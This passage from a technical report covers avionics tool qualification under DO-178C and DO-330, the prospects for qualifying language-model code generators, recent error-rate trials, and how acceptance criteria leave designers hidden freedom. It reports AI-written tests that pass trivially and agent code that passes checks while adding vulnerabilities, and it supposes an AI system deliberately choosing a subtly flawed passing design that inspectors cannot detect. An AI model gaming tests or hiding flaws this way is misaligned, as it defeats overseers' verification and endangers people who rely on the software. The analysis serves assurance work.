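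Whether criterion 2 or 3 applies depends on how the team uses the tool. For example, a static analyser examines code without running it, and can look for calculations that might overflow. If it only replaces a person's search for overflows, criterion 3 applies. If the team also leaves out the code that would have caught an overflow in flight, criterion 2 applies, because that code is no longer there to catch an overflow the analyser missed.

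Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, suggests how a team could move from TQL-5 to TQL-4. It could first qualify a tool at TQL-5 and keep the other checks. If records later showed that some of those checks never found an error, the team could use the records to support qualification at TQL-4 and drop the checks. Such records are good evidence only for software similar to what the tool has already examined.

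### What levels 1 and 5 require

A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool. It divides the work between the tool's developer and its user. At level 1 the main steps are:

1. The user writes operational requirements, which state what the project needs the tool to do.
2. The developer turns these into detailed requirements covering every function of the tool, including any that the user did not request. For a code generator, they include every rule for translating a design into code.
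3. The developer designs and writes the tool, recording which requirement each part serves. This record is called traceability.
4. Reviewers check the requirements, the design and the code.
5. Testers run tests based on the requirements, including tests with faulty inputs. The aim is to make sure that the tool doesn't respond to a problem by producing wrong output.
6. The testers measure structural coverage, which shows how much of the tool's own code the tests have exercised.
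7. The user installs the tool where the project will use it and validates it there, both by reviewing the operational requirements and by running the tool to see whether it meets the project's actual needs.

Throughout, both parties keep the tool and its documents under configuration control, so that nobody relies on a version other than the one they tested. They also consider whether any known fault could affect the project. Pothon compares the effort to that of developing the flight software.

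Structural coverage can reveal a problem that none of the requirements mentions. If tests for every requirement leave some code unused, either the tests are incomplete or the code does something nobody asked for. The strictest form, which DO-178C requires for level A software, also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a warning should sound if an aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. There are eight combinations of these conditions, but four are enough:

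| Low? | Wheels up? | Flaps up? | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in height, the first and third only in the wheels, and the last two only in the flaps. The result changes in each pair. These tests would not reveal whether the engineers had forgotten a fourth condition, such as the aircraft's speed.

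A level 5 tool can be qualified without the developer supplying its requirements, design or source code. The user states what the tool must do, tests it in the project's own environment, and controls which version is used. People accept opaque designs in much the same way. Aviation rules allow this approach for a tool that can only miss errors, but not for one that could introduce an error into level A software that nobody will read.

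### A generator whose output nobody reviews

SCADE is a widely used system for designing control software. Engineers draw a diagram of the calculations, and a code generator called KCG translates it into a programming language, usually C. Suppose a team uses KCG for level A software and doesn't plan to review the C code. The code becomes part of the aircraft's software, so criterion 1 applies and the table gives TQL-1. Ansys qualifies KCG at that level.

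*Scade 6*, by Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, describes how KCG's makers prepared it for qualification. They wrote formal definitions of the design language and of the steps that translate it. One team used these to write the generator, and an independent team used them to test it. KCG has about 50,000 lines of code, and its detailed design runs to more than 1,000 pages. By 2017, about a hundred level A aircraft systems had used SCADE and KCG. Qualification is strong evidence that the generator is correct, but it is not a proof. Although two of the paper's three authors worked for the company that makes KCG, the paper acknowledges that nobody had yet completed a computer-checked proof of the translation.

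According to Ansys, a team can claim the following credit:

| What the team has to show | How it can do so with KCG |
|---|---|
| The C code matches the detailed design and the software's architecture | Qualification covers this |
| The code is verifiable, follows the coding rules and is traceable to the design | Qualification covers this |
| The code is accurate and consistent | Qualification covers most of this, but the team still analyses running time, memory use and possible overflows |
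| The code works with any handwritten parts | The team reviews the connections |
| The compiled program meets its requirements | The team tests it on the aircraft's type of computer |
| The diagram itself is right | The team reviews and simulates it |

The team must also confirm that KCG reported no errors when it generated the code. The most important limit is in the last row of the table. As Pothon explains, qualification gives confidence that the code contains what is in the diagram, but it does not verify the diagram. If an engineer draws a control law that moves a rudder the wrong way, KCG will generate code that moves it the wrong way.

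Approval covers a tool's use on a particular system, so the next project has to make the case again. It can reuse much of the evidence, and Ansys supplies the documents that authorities have audited on past projects.

### Checking the output instead

KCG needs no qualification at any software level if the team fully verifies the C code it generates. But Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, warns that the team then earns less certification credit. Tests of a qualified generator on representative designs can sometimes replace part of the detailed testing of each program, whereas a team using an unqualified generator has to do all of that testing.

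Other tools can do some of the checking. Pothon describes a team that generates the code with two separately developed generators and compares the results with a third program. The aircraft uses only the first generator's code. By Pothon's reasoning, that generator needs no qualification, while the second generator and the comparison program together need only TQL-5, because they can miss an error but not insert one. That is much easier than qualifying one generator at TQL-1. However, both generators may make the same mistake, especially if they share a software library, and Knight and Leveson's experiment gives good reason to worry about this. Pothon stresses that this reasoning is a personal view, and an industry forum discussed the question without reaching agreement.

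*Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, by Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, describes how Airbus combined qualification with output checking. Airbus had qualified its own code generator, which turned SCADE diagrams into C, under the previous version of the standard. A purchased compiler then translated the C into machine instructions. Airbus didn't know enough about how the compiler worked internally to qualify it, and verifying all the compiled code would have been too slow and expensive.

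The engineers therefore prevented the compiler from optimising the code, so it turned each symbol in the diagrams, such as a filter or a delay, into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. They tested each pattern once and checked automatically that the compiled instructions for every symbol matched a tested pattern.

This made the program slower. The unoptimised program needed four instructions to add two numbers: two to load them from memory, one to add them and one to store the result. An optimising compiler can often keep the numbers inside the processor and use one instruction. With all its optimisations switched on, the purchased compiler reduced the program's worst-case running time by 18.4 per cent. Airbus accepted the slower program because its engineers could not have verified the optimised output in the same way.

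The team also tried CompCert, a compiler whose makers have mathematically proved that its output preserves the meaning of the C program. It reduced the worst-case running time by 12 per cent. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), an announcement from the company that sells CompCert, reports that CompCert was qualified in early 2026 for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners. AbsInt calls this the first time that anyone could claim credit for using a compiler on critical flight software under DO-178C. A team can now verify some properties in the C code without testing for them again in the compiled program.

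### Chips and cars

DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware, dates from 2000 and follows similar reasoning. Engineers first ask whether someone independently checks the tool's output, for instance by testing the finished device. If so, the tool needs no further assessment. Otherwise, the assessment it needs depends on how critical the hardware is and whether the tool helps to design it or only to verify it. A team can also rely on a relevant record of the tool's earlier use.

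Chip designers usually check the tool's output, since they have to verify the layout and test the chip anyway. A program like AlphaChip could therefore place the blocks of an aircraft's chip without being qualified, as long as independent checks, including equivalence checking, covered the result. The tools that perform those checks might then need assessment. Rapita Systems notes that engineers can also apply DO-330 to hardware tools.

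Car makers use ISO 26262, which gives each tool a tool confidence level from 1, which requires no qualification, to 3, which requires the strongest evidence. The level depends on whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce or miss an error in a safety-related system, and on how likely someone is to prevent or detect that malfunction.

### Why evidence about a tool can cover output nobody reads

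A code generator can produce endless different programs from a limited set of fixed rules. Suppose a flight program uses 200 kinds of symbol in 50,000 places. If the generator translates each kind in the same way wherever it appears, engineers can check 200 translations and the rules for joining them, instead of 50,000 pieces of code. SCADE's language suits this approach because a symbol's behaviour doesn't depend on where an engineer uses it. The generated code is also understandable, even if nobody reads it, because a reader could trace each part to a symbol in the diagram and a rule in the generator.

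A search program has no rules of this kind to check. Engineers could have required, at most, that the program that evolved the ST5 antenna return the best-scoring design it found. A correct program could still have returned a bad antenna if the score or the simulator was wrong. Qualifying the program would have given NASA little reason to trust the antenna, so NASA was right to test the antenna itself.

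That choice is harder for flight software, because verifying code under DO-178C takes more than testing. Engineers must also show that level A code is traceable to its detailed requirements. If a search produced a program and nobody could say what each part was for, the program could fail this objective however many tests it passed. The team would then have to persuade the authority to accept other evidence.

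A complicated tool could produce output that a simpler tool can check. Programs that search for mathematical proofs about software are often hard to qualify. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated having such a program write out its proof as a certificate and qualifying only a separate program that checks it. Checking is often much easier than searching. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right, however someone found them. An opaque search could also supply a certificate, if its designers can state the requirement precisely enough to prove.

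## Qualifying machine-learning generators

If nobody verified the output of a neural network that wrote level A flight software, a team would have to qualify the network at TQL-1, as Ansys does with KCG. Qualification at that level relies on translation rules that people have written down, and a network has none. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts until the network does well on examples.

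### The level 1 demands, one by one

The user can write the operational requirements fairly easily, for instance that the network must turn each numbered requirement into C code that follows the project's coding rules. The detailed requirements are much harder to write. KCG's include every rule for translating a diagram, so a tester knows what output to expect. For a network, the developer can write little more than "the code shall implement the requirement", and the tester has to work out the correct output each time. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the same problem in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, where the intended behaviour of airborne networks emerges from training rather than from "shall" statements. A general-purpose language model also has countless functions that the project did not request, and DO-330 requires the developer to describe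 those too.

A language model also lacks internal traceability. An engineer can find the lines of KCG that translate a filter, but nobody can identify the weights in a language model that do so. The flight code the model writes may still be traceable. It may be readable, and the model can label each function with the requirement it serves, so that a person can check the labels.

Structural coverage is easy to achieve but shows very little. Take a network with a single artificial neuron, which outputs 1 if

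w₁a + w₂b > t

and 0 otherwise. With both weights equal to 1 and t = 1.5, it computes "a and b". With t = 0.5, it computes "a or b". The code is the same in both cases. Two tests, one with both inputs at 1 and one with both at 0, run all of it and produce both outcomes, which satisfies even the strictest form of coverage. Both versions also pass both tests. If the engineers wanted "and" but training produced "or", full coverage would not reveal the error. Larger networks run the same few instructions over and over with different weights, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can give 100 per cent coverage. In an ordinary program, unused code can alert testers to a function that nobody asked for. An unwanted behaviour in a network has no code of its own.

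Engineers can make a network's output repeatable, with some effort. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random, but engineers can make it always pick the most likely. The output may still vary because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A server may change the order when it handles several requests at once, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the program picks. The rest of the code may then differ too. Engineers can prevent this by running a fixed copy of the model on their own computer, with a fixed order of operations.

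Even a repeatable model may translate the same requirement differently when the surrounding text changes, whereas KCG translates a symbol the same way wherever it appears. Testers therefore can't check 200 of the model's translations and assume the rest are correct.

Version control depends on who holds the weights. A team with its own copy can keep it for the decades that an aircraft type stays in service, but a team that rents access relies on the vendor to keep the old version running. Some vendors offer dated versions. The trial in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) used one of these, the GPT-5.5 release of 23 April 2026. The team must also record the prompt, the settings and any other programs the model could use. When the maker of a conventional tool fixes a fault, engineers can see which lines changed and repeat the affected tests. Retraining may change every weight,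 so engineers would have to repeat every test.

Peter Seres works for Astra Labs, which develops language-model tools for checking safety-critical projects. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) concludes that DO-330 qualification is "currently not feasible for LLMs" and proposes that teams instead track everything a model generates and record whether someone has reviewed it. The conclusion seems right for a generator at level 1. It is less clear at level 5, where a team can qualify a checking tool without knowing how it works. A frozen model that looks for errors might qualify if the team could state which errors it finds and show by testing that it finds them.

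### Networks that fly and networks that design

Most official documents on AI in aviation are about approving a trained network that runs on the aircraft and so has to perform well in flight. For example, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that spots other aircraft. A model that writes code on the ground does not run on the aircraft, so its mistakes endanger an aircraft only if they remain in the code.

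In Europe the main text is EASA's *Concept Paper*, which has reached its second issue. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write standards for the industry, are drafting a joint standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has published a roadmap for AI safety assurance. All of them deal mainly with AI in operation:

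| Document | Date and status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024; early guidance, not a rule | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Also reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025; a proposed rule | General specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act |
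| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; publication planned for the end of 2026 | Networks trained in advance on labelled examples and then frozen, for functions up to level C |
| FAA roadmap | 2024; a strategy | Principles for approving AI, and for using it to improve safety |

EASA's concept paper has an objective about tools, LM-03. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a team must qualify its training software if it wants credit for that software reliably producing a safe network. EASA prefers teams to rely on the training software as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen network. The training software is itself a conventional program, unlike a code-writing model, which is a network that produces conventional programs.

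*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE standards committee, sets out how to develop a network and build it into an aircraft or air traffic system, but does not discuss networks that write software. The first ballot on the draft standard drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the new date.

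According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's roadmap contains principles rather than detailed rules. Two of these are that the first approvals should go to networks that do not learn in service, and that responsibility stays with the people who design a system, so nobody should treat the AI as a person. The FAA agrees on the necessary evidence case by case, as it has for a small network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose a level D function in which the pilot makes the decision. The FAA has also criticised ED-324 for concentrating on how developers make a network instead of evaluating the finished one.

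EASA has addressed tools on the ground more directly. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) advises that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety-related work without this check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This principle, already in DO-178C, leaves open how anyone could qualify a network at the highest level. More detailed advice may come from outside aviation, since ELISA notes that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

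### Five routes for an applicant

An applicant can treat the model like a human programmer and verify all its code under DO-178C. The evidence is the same as for handwritten code, so the authority doesn't have to accept anything new. But the savings are small. If verification takes 80 per cent of the budget, the upper figure Ansys gives, a model that did all the other work for free would save only 20 per cent. Teams will therefore be tempted to let the model write the tests too, and this approach is most likely to fail when they do. In an example from Seres, a function converts a sensor reading into a temperature, and a generated test compares the function's result with a second call to the same function, so the test passes even if the temperature is wrong.

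Qualifying a small conventional checker may be cheaper than qualifying the generator. A checker can miss errors but cannot introduce them, so it needs no more than TQL-4 even for level A software, and it can check code from any source. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes a set of checking programs that its developers used first on engineers' code and then on code from two language models. Most of the work is in writing contracts, which state exactly what each part of the code must do. In several cases the models wrote code that fitted a module's interface without the interface contract in the prompt, but the developers still needed the contract to prove that the code behaved correctly.

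This route fails where a contract is wrong or incomplete. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), a language model built a project around a core with computer-checked proofs, but a small outer layer of C++ had no proof. The project passed 265 tests, though the model had written them itself, and 12 hours of automatically generated inputs caused no crash.

The model could instead write the input for a qualified generator, such as a SCADE diagram for KCG. The team reviews and simulates the diagram as it would an engineer's, and claims the usual credit for KCG. It has to buy KCG and do the review, but a diagram is usually easier to check than C code. As with an engineer's diagram, KCG will not correct mistakes that the reviewers miss.

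Applicants can also use the model only for software whose failure would do little harm. This reduces the evidence they need, but a generator whose level D code goes unchecked must still be qualified to TQL-4. They also need a safety assessment showing that a failure would be minor. That assessment stops being valid if people rely on the software more than expected, for instance if pilots stop questioning the recommended altitude.

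A statistical argument would treat the generator itself as the article under test. Suppose a frozen model writes 3,000 modules, and engineers verify every one in full and find no fault. They can then say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 module in 1,000 is faulty. If a project uses 200 unchecked modules, the chance that at least one is faulty could still be as high as

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18 per cent.

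That might be tolerable for a program that only advises people, but not for flight controls. The engineers would also have verified 15 times as many modules as the project uses, and would have to start again whenever the model changed. The result would not hold if the project's modules were harder than the samples.

### Error rates in recent trials

The trials with the clearest error rates took place outside certification projects. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with language models that can run programs and correct their own mistakes. The task was the original one, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each of 23 models attempted it in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed at once and 4 gave a wrong answer in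 200 screening tests. The other 48 versions then ran on a million random inputs:

| Failures in a million inputs | Versions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 10 to 99 | 2 |
| 100 to 999 | 18 |
| 10,469 | 1 |

More than half of the versions never failed, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex. The worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. A program with that failure rate has a 12 per cent chance of passing 200 tests, so passing a short screening test is weak evidence of reliability.

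The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is big enough. Models from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages. Twenty-one versions failed on at least one input, and of the 210 possible pairs of these versions, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

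Ron and colleagues also combined three versions by voting, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. But one bad version caused more than half of all the failures and the other 47 averaged only 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that version.

Sion and April tested how well models check code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small Python services, such as a room-booking system, along with its own tests. Its services were correct in all 15 runs, so the researchers used 46 planted faults to compare the tests:

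| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The session that wrote the code | 85% |
| A fresh session of the same model | 95% |
| A fresh session of GPT-5.5 | 85% |

Each fresh session first wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code. Sessions of the same model that worked only from the specification caught 91 per cent. GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it was less capable at this task, so the trial does not rule out a benefit from using a different company's model.

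The researchers' testing software also counted tests written in one common style as failures because it could not run them. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed invalid. The researchers discovered it after the model that wrote the code had rejected the results. A team that qualifies a checker should therefore also check the software that runs it.

Small, older models do much worse. Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, gave models 5,000 C programming tasks of the kind found in embedded systems. With CodeLlama 7B, a model from 2023, the rate of security defects was 49 per cent, falling to 19 per cent when analysis tools reported errors back to the model for repair. These figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that conventional tools can remove many faults and still leave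 many behind.

### Ten thousand lines and a 99 per cent checker

Suppose a model writes 10,000 lines of code, and a checker catches 99 per cent of the faults. How many remain depends on how many there were. If the checker misses each fault independently, the results are:

| Faults before checking | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
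| 500 | 5 | 99% |

The team doesn't know the values in the first column but can estimate them roughly from the checker's results. If the checker finds 99 faults, about one probably remains, and if it finds 495, about five probably do. A long list of repaired faults is therefore a reason to distrust the code.

This estimate is far too low if the generator and the checker share a blind spot. Suppose that 10 of 100 faults come from a misreading of the specification that the checker tends to repeat, so that it catches only 20 per cent of them. It still catches 99 per cent of the other 90. The number left is

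90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.80 = 8.9.

The checker would report about 91 faults. Anyone who trusted the 99 per cent figure would conclude that one was left, when there were nine. A second checker with the same blind spot would leave about eight. A person who compared the code with the requirements and caught half of the misreadings would find more of the remaining faults, even with a much lower catch rate overall.

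Sion and April's trial may be an example. In every run on their equipment-loan service, the builder's tests and all the tests by fresh sessions of the same model missed the same one of 15 planted faults. GPT-5.5 did no better on that fault. A conventional checker is less likely to repeat a model's misreading, but it can miss other errors. For example, a program that looks only for overflows would always pass the wrong circle formula.

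The 99 per cent figure must therefore come from faults like those the generator makes. A team can collect these by having the model write code for earlier projects whose correct behaviour engineers have established. It can also look for misreadings before any code exists. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification. Fresh sessions of Claude that saw only the specification often asked about two of them, including whether an empty identification key was valid. The session that wrote the code never raised either point.

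## Finding what the acceptance criteria leave to the designer

Every specification leaves some choices to the designer, as the one in Sion and April's trial did. Anyone who accepts a design needs to know how many such choices the designer made and whether any of them could do harm.

### The acceptance set

Suppose a design d must meet n acceptance criteria, c₁ to cₙ. The acceptance set is

A = {d : c₁(d) and c₂(d) and … and cₙ(d)},

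or all the designs that would pass every check. The criteria guarantee that the finished design belongs to A, but the designer alone decides which member of A it is.

This freedom, measured in bits, is log₂ of the number of designs in A. One bit is a choice between two options. If a design has 1,000 independent parameters, and each can take any of four values without failing a check, A contains 4¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰⁰ designs. The designer has 2,000 bits of choice, enough to store a 250-character message at 8 bits per character.

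Real designs are harder to count, partly because a dimension that varies continuously has infinitely many values. Engineers should therefore count only the differences that a workshop can reproduce. If a wire may bend anywhere within a range of 4 degrees and the workshop is accurate to 1 degree, the designer can choose among about four angles, which provides about 2 bits. Parameters also interact, so varying them one at a time overstates the designer's freedom. For example, each wire on a chip might have room to be slightly longer, but if all the wires on one path were longer, the signal would arrive late.

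*Watermarking Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection*, by Kahng, Lach and colleagues, gives an example small enough to count exactly. It has 14 yes-or-no variables, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, of which 556 satisfy the 30 conditions for a solution. Measured in bits, the designer's freedom fell from 14 to 9.1, so the 30 conditions removed only about a third of it. The researchers then converted a sentence naming their paper's subject and their laboratory into 38 further conditions, which left two solutions. Someone who picked one of the 556 at random would have a 2 in 556 chance of choosing one of those two.

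### Signatures in chip layouts

Chip companies can use the same idea, called watermarking, to prove that a competitor has copied a layout. It is good evidence that the freedom in real designs is large and that a designer can use it. In 1998 Kahng, Mantik and colleagues, in *Robust IP Watermarking Methodologies for Physical Design*, tried it on industrial chip designs:

1. Commercial software places the standard cells in rows, as usual.
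2. The owner writes a message, such as "Placed by QP on 10-10-97". A program uses it to select some cells and to assign each one to either an odd-numbered or an even-numbered row.
3. The program swaps cells with their neighbours until the selected ones are in the right kind of row.
4. The commercial software corrects any overlaps, which moves a few of the selected cells back, and then draws the wires.

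Each selected cell carries one bit. An unmarked layout would put about half of the cells in the right kind of row by luck. If the owner selected X cells and x of them are in the wrong kind of row, the chance of so good a match is

P = Σ C(X, i)/2ˣ, summed over i from 0 to x, with 2 raised to the power X (capital) in the denominator.

For a design with 20,577 cells, the results were:

| Cells selected | Cells in the right rows | Extra wire | Odds of a chance match |
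|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 50 | 0.1% | 5 in 10¹⁰ |
| 224 | 201 | 0.4% | 6 in 10³⁷ |
| 896 | 797 | 1.5% | 2 in 10¹³⁶ |
| 1,792 | 1,597 | 2.3% | 7 in 10²⁷⁴ |

Later methods affect the layout even less. Zhang, Rajarathnam and colleagues (2024), in *ICMarks*, report no loss of wirelength or timing on standard test designs, where the best earlier method had added up to 1.4 per cent more wire. Kahng and Liu (2026), in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*, hide marks in the order of neighbouring cells, the number of flip-flops that certain clock buffers drive, and the directions of wires. On a version of Ariane with about 190,000 cells, their marks changed the total wirelength by less than 0.01 per cent. The odds of a chance match were below 1 in 10³⁰⁰ on that design and below 1 in 10³² on all eight of their test designs. Koushanfar and Hong put a signature into the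 design before layout, with odds of a chance match below 1 in 10¹⁰² and no extra registers.

Kahng and Liu publish their whole method except for a secret key. Someone who has the layout and the method but not the key can't work out which cells carry the mark. An inspector who finds nothing odd in a layout therefore has little evidence that its designer hid nothing in it.

This freedom has limits. Kahng and colleagues note that good layouts of the same circuit tend to resemble each other, so a demanding quality requirement removes many options. A watermark also only identifies its owner, and sign-off would reveal any change to what the circuit computes. But Kahng and Liu point out that layouts of the same circuit can differ substantially in timing, power use and ease of manufacture. A designer who can choose among millions of layouts has some control over any property that sign-off does not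 measure.

### Models that are equal on the test

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when models that had done equally well in tests behaved differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, which resembles the training data but was not used in training.

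One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate of β per day and stay infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D.

If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. If β is 1.2 and D is 1, it is also 0.2. Data from the first weeks would fit both versions equally well. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

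1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD),

which is 30 per cent in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. More early data of the same kind would not help much. Someone has to measure how long patients stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A classifier's standard score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

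They also trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of these estimated the risk almost identically for the four types of camera used in training, but differed clearly for a fifth. Comparing the two on the first four types would have given no reason to prefer either.

Explaining a model does not remove this difficulty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model from a set of equally good ones, and another training run could have produced a model that works differently. Similarly, an engineer may know why a design passes but not why the search returned that design instead of another.

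### Chance, pressure and purpose

In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, chance determined whatever the tests left open. It probably also determined many of the bends in the ST5 antenna. The effects of chance are unpredictable but not biased towards harm. If one in 1,000 passing designs has a dangerous flaw, picking a passing design at random will produce a flawed one 0.1 per cent of the time.

When the acceptance criteria leave a choice open, an optimising search picks whichever option improves the score. Suppose a coating that prevents corrosion adds 1 per cent to a bracket's mass, and corrosion isn't among the criteria. A search for the lightest bracket will leave out the coating every time, just as the optimiser in the earlier example left out the bar that would have resisted a sideways load. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argue that optimised systems in general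 are robust to the uncertainties they were designed for but hypersensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes.

Structural engineers see a related effect in panels with stiffening ribs. A panel may buckle as a whole or only between its ribs. If the loads that cause these two kinds of buckling are far apart, the optimiser can usually save metal by bringing them closer together. Each kind of buckling may then promote the other. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues crushed five aluminium panels designed with optimisation software, and in all five the final failure showed significant interaction between buckling modes. The software relied on linear buckling theory, which does not account for this interaction.

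A designer may also deliberately choose a passing design for a property that the criteria don't mention. The owner of a watermark does this harmlessly, but an AI system with aims of its own might do it for worse reasons. A flaw found in only one passing design in 1,000 is then still a risk, because a designer who wants the flaw can choose that design.

Reviewers can often tell whether a feature came from chance or pressure by running the search several times. A feature that changes from run to run is probably due to chance. One that appears in every run but disappears when they change the score is more likely due to pressure. Purpose is harder to recognise because a designer can imitate either pattern.

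### What people often forget to specify

Some properties are missing from specifications more often than others, usually because they don't show up in a short test of a new article:

| Property | How a design could pass and still cause trouble | A criterion that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour outside the specified range | An amplifier tested from 0 to 40 °C produces a false signal at −5 °C | Require a safe shutdown outside the range, and test it |
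| Ageing | A narrow wire on a chip slowly loses metal and breaks after two years | Limit the current for each width of wire |
| Emissions | A circuit works but interferes with a nearby radio | Measure its radio emissions in a shielded room |
| Repairability | One printed part replaces six bolted ones, so a single crack means replacing everything | List the parts that a technician must be able to change |
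| Dependence on one supplier or tool | Only the program that made the design can modify it | Have another company make a trial change |

Criteria for several of these already exist. In 1998 Kahng and colleagues listed limits on electromigration, the gradual movement of metal in a wire that carries a heavy current, among the usual constraints on chip wiring. By a common rule of thumb, a wire's life falls with the square of the current per unit of cross-section, so halving its width at the same current would cut its life to a quarter. If nobody entered the limit, a search that scores only area would tend to narrow wires and shorten their lives.

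Relying on a supplier can also hide some of the designer's choices. Kahng, Lach and colleagues (2001), in *Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection*, found that each unused logic block in one family of FPGAs had 12 one-bit settings that did not affect the circuit. A design with 100 unused blocks therefore had 1,200 bits that the designer could set freely. The manufacturer kept the format of the settings confidential to protect its customers' designs from being copied, which also made it hard for anyone else to examine those bits.

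In software, people often leave security out of the acceptance criteria. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines code from AI agents that passed its verification checks but failed to achieve the security purpose of the task. In 52 of 170 cases, the agent had introduced a new vulnerability, sometimes in additional files such as configuration files and build scripts. *SecProbe* (2026) had AI agents repair security faults, and an expert judged 8 of the 100 repairs that passed the tests to be incomplete. The expert reviewed only 41 of the 353 repairs in the trial, so the true number may be higher.

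### Comparing designs that pass

Engineers can look for missing criteria by producing several passing designs and examining how they differ. If half of all passing designs have some property, five chosen at random will include designs with and without it 94 per cent of the time. If only one in ten has it, five will include both kinds 41 per cent of the time, and engineers need 29 for a 95 per cent chance. If one in 1,000 has it, they need about 3,000 for the same chance.

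This method can work well for common differences. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) measured how often equally good models disagreed about the same person. In one experiment, a small collection of models gave nearly the same answer as a set of about 2 million, provided the researchers varied the training data as well as the settings. Engineers should similarly vary the program, the starting point and the people who set up the search. Even then, they will miss anything that every search leaves out, such as the anti-corrosion coating.

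Once engineers have two different designs, they need a test that distinguishes them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest such test for two models of cause and effect that fit the same data. For two brackets, the test might be a sideways push. Someone must then decide whether the difference matters and, if so, write a new criterion.

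### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct remedy is to add criteria. A criterion that half of the remaining designs pass removes one bit, and one that only a thousandth pass removes about ten. Removing all 2,000 bits in the earlier example would take 2,000 criteria of the first kind or about 200 of the second. This isn't necessary, since most of the remaining choices are harmless. The new criteria should concern properties that could cause harm, because even a set of two designs may contain a dangerous one.

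Each criterion also costs money to check, sometimes repeatedly. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a process that audits programs for security defects even when they meet their specification. After each round of repairs, the program must repeat the preceding stage before another audit. Too many constraints can also make the design worse. Changing the score used to judge designs may cost less than adding constraints. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* does this in a model of a forest with firebreaks, by giving extra weight to very large losses. This greatly reduces the number of disastrous fires but somewhat lowers the average yield.

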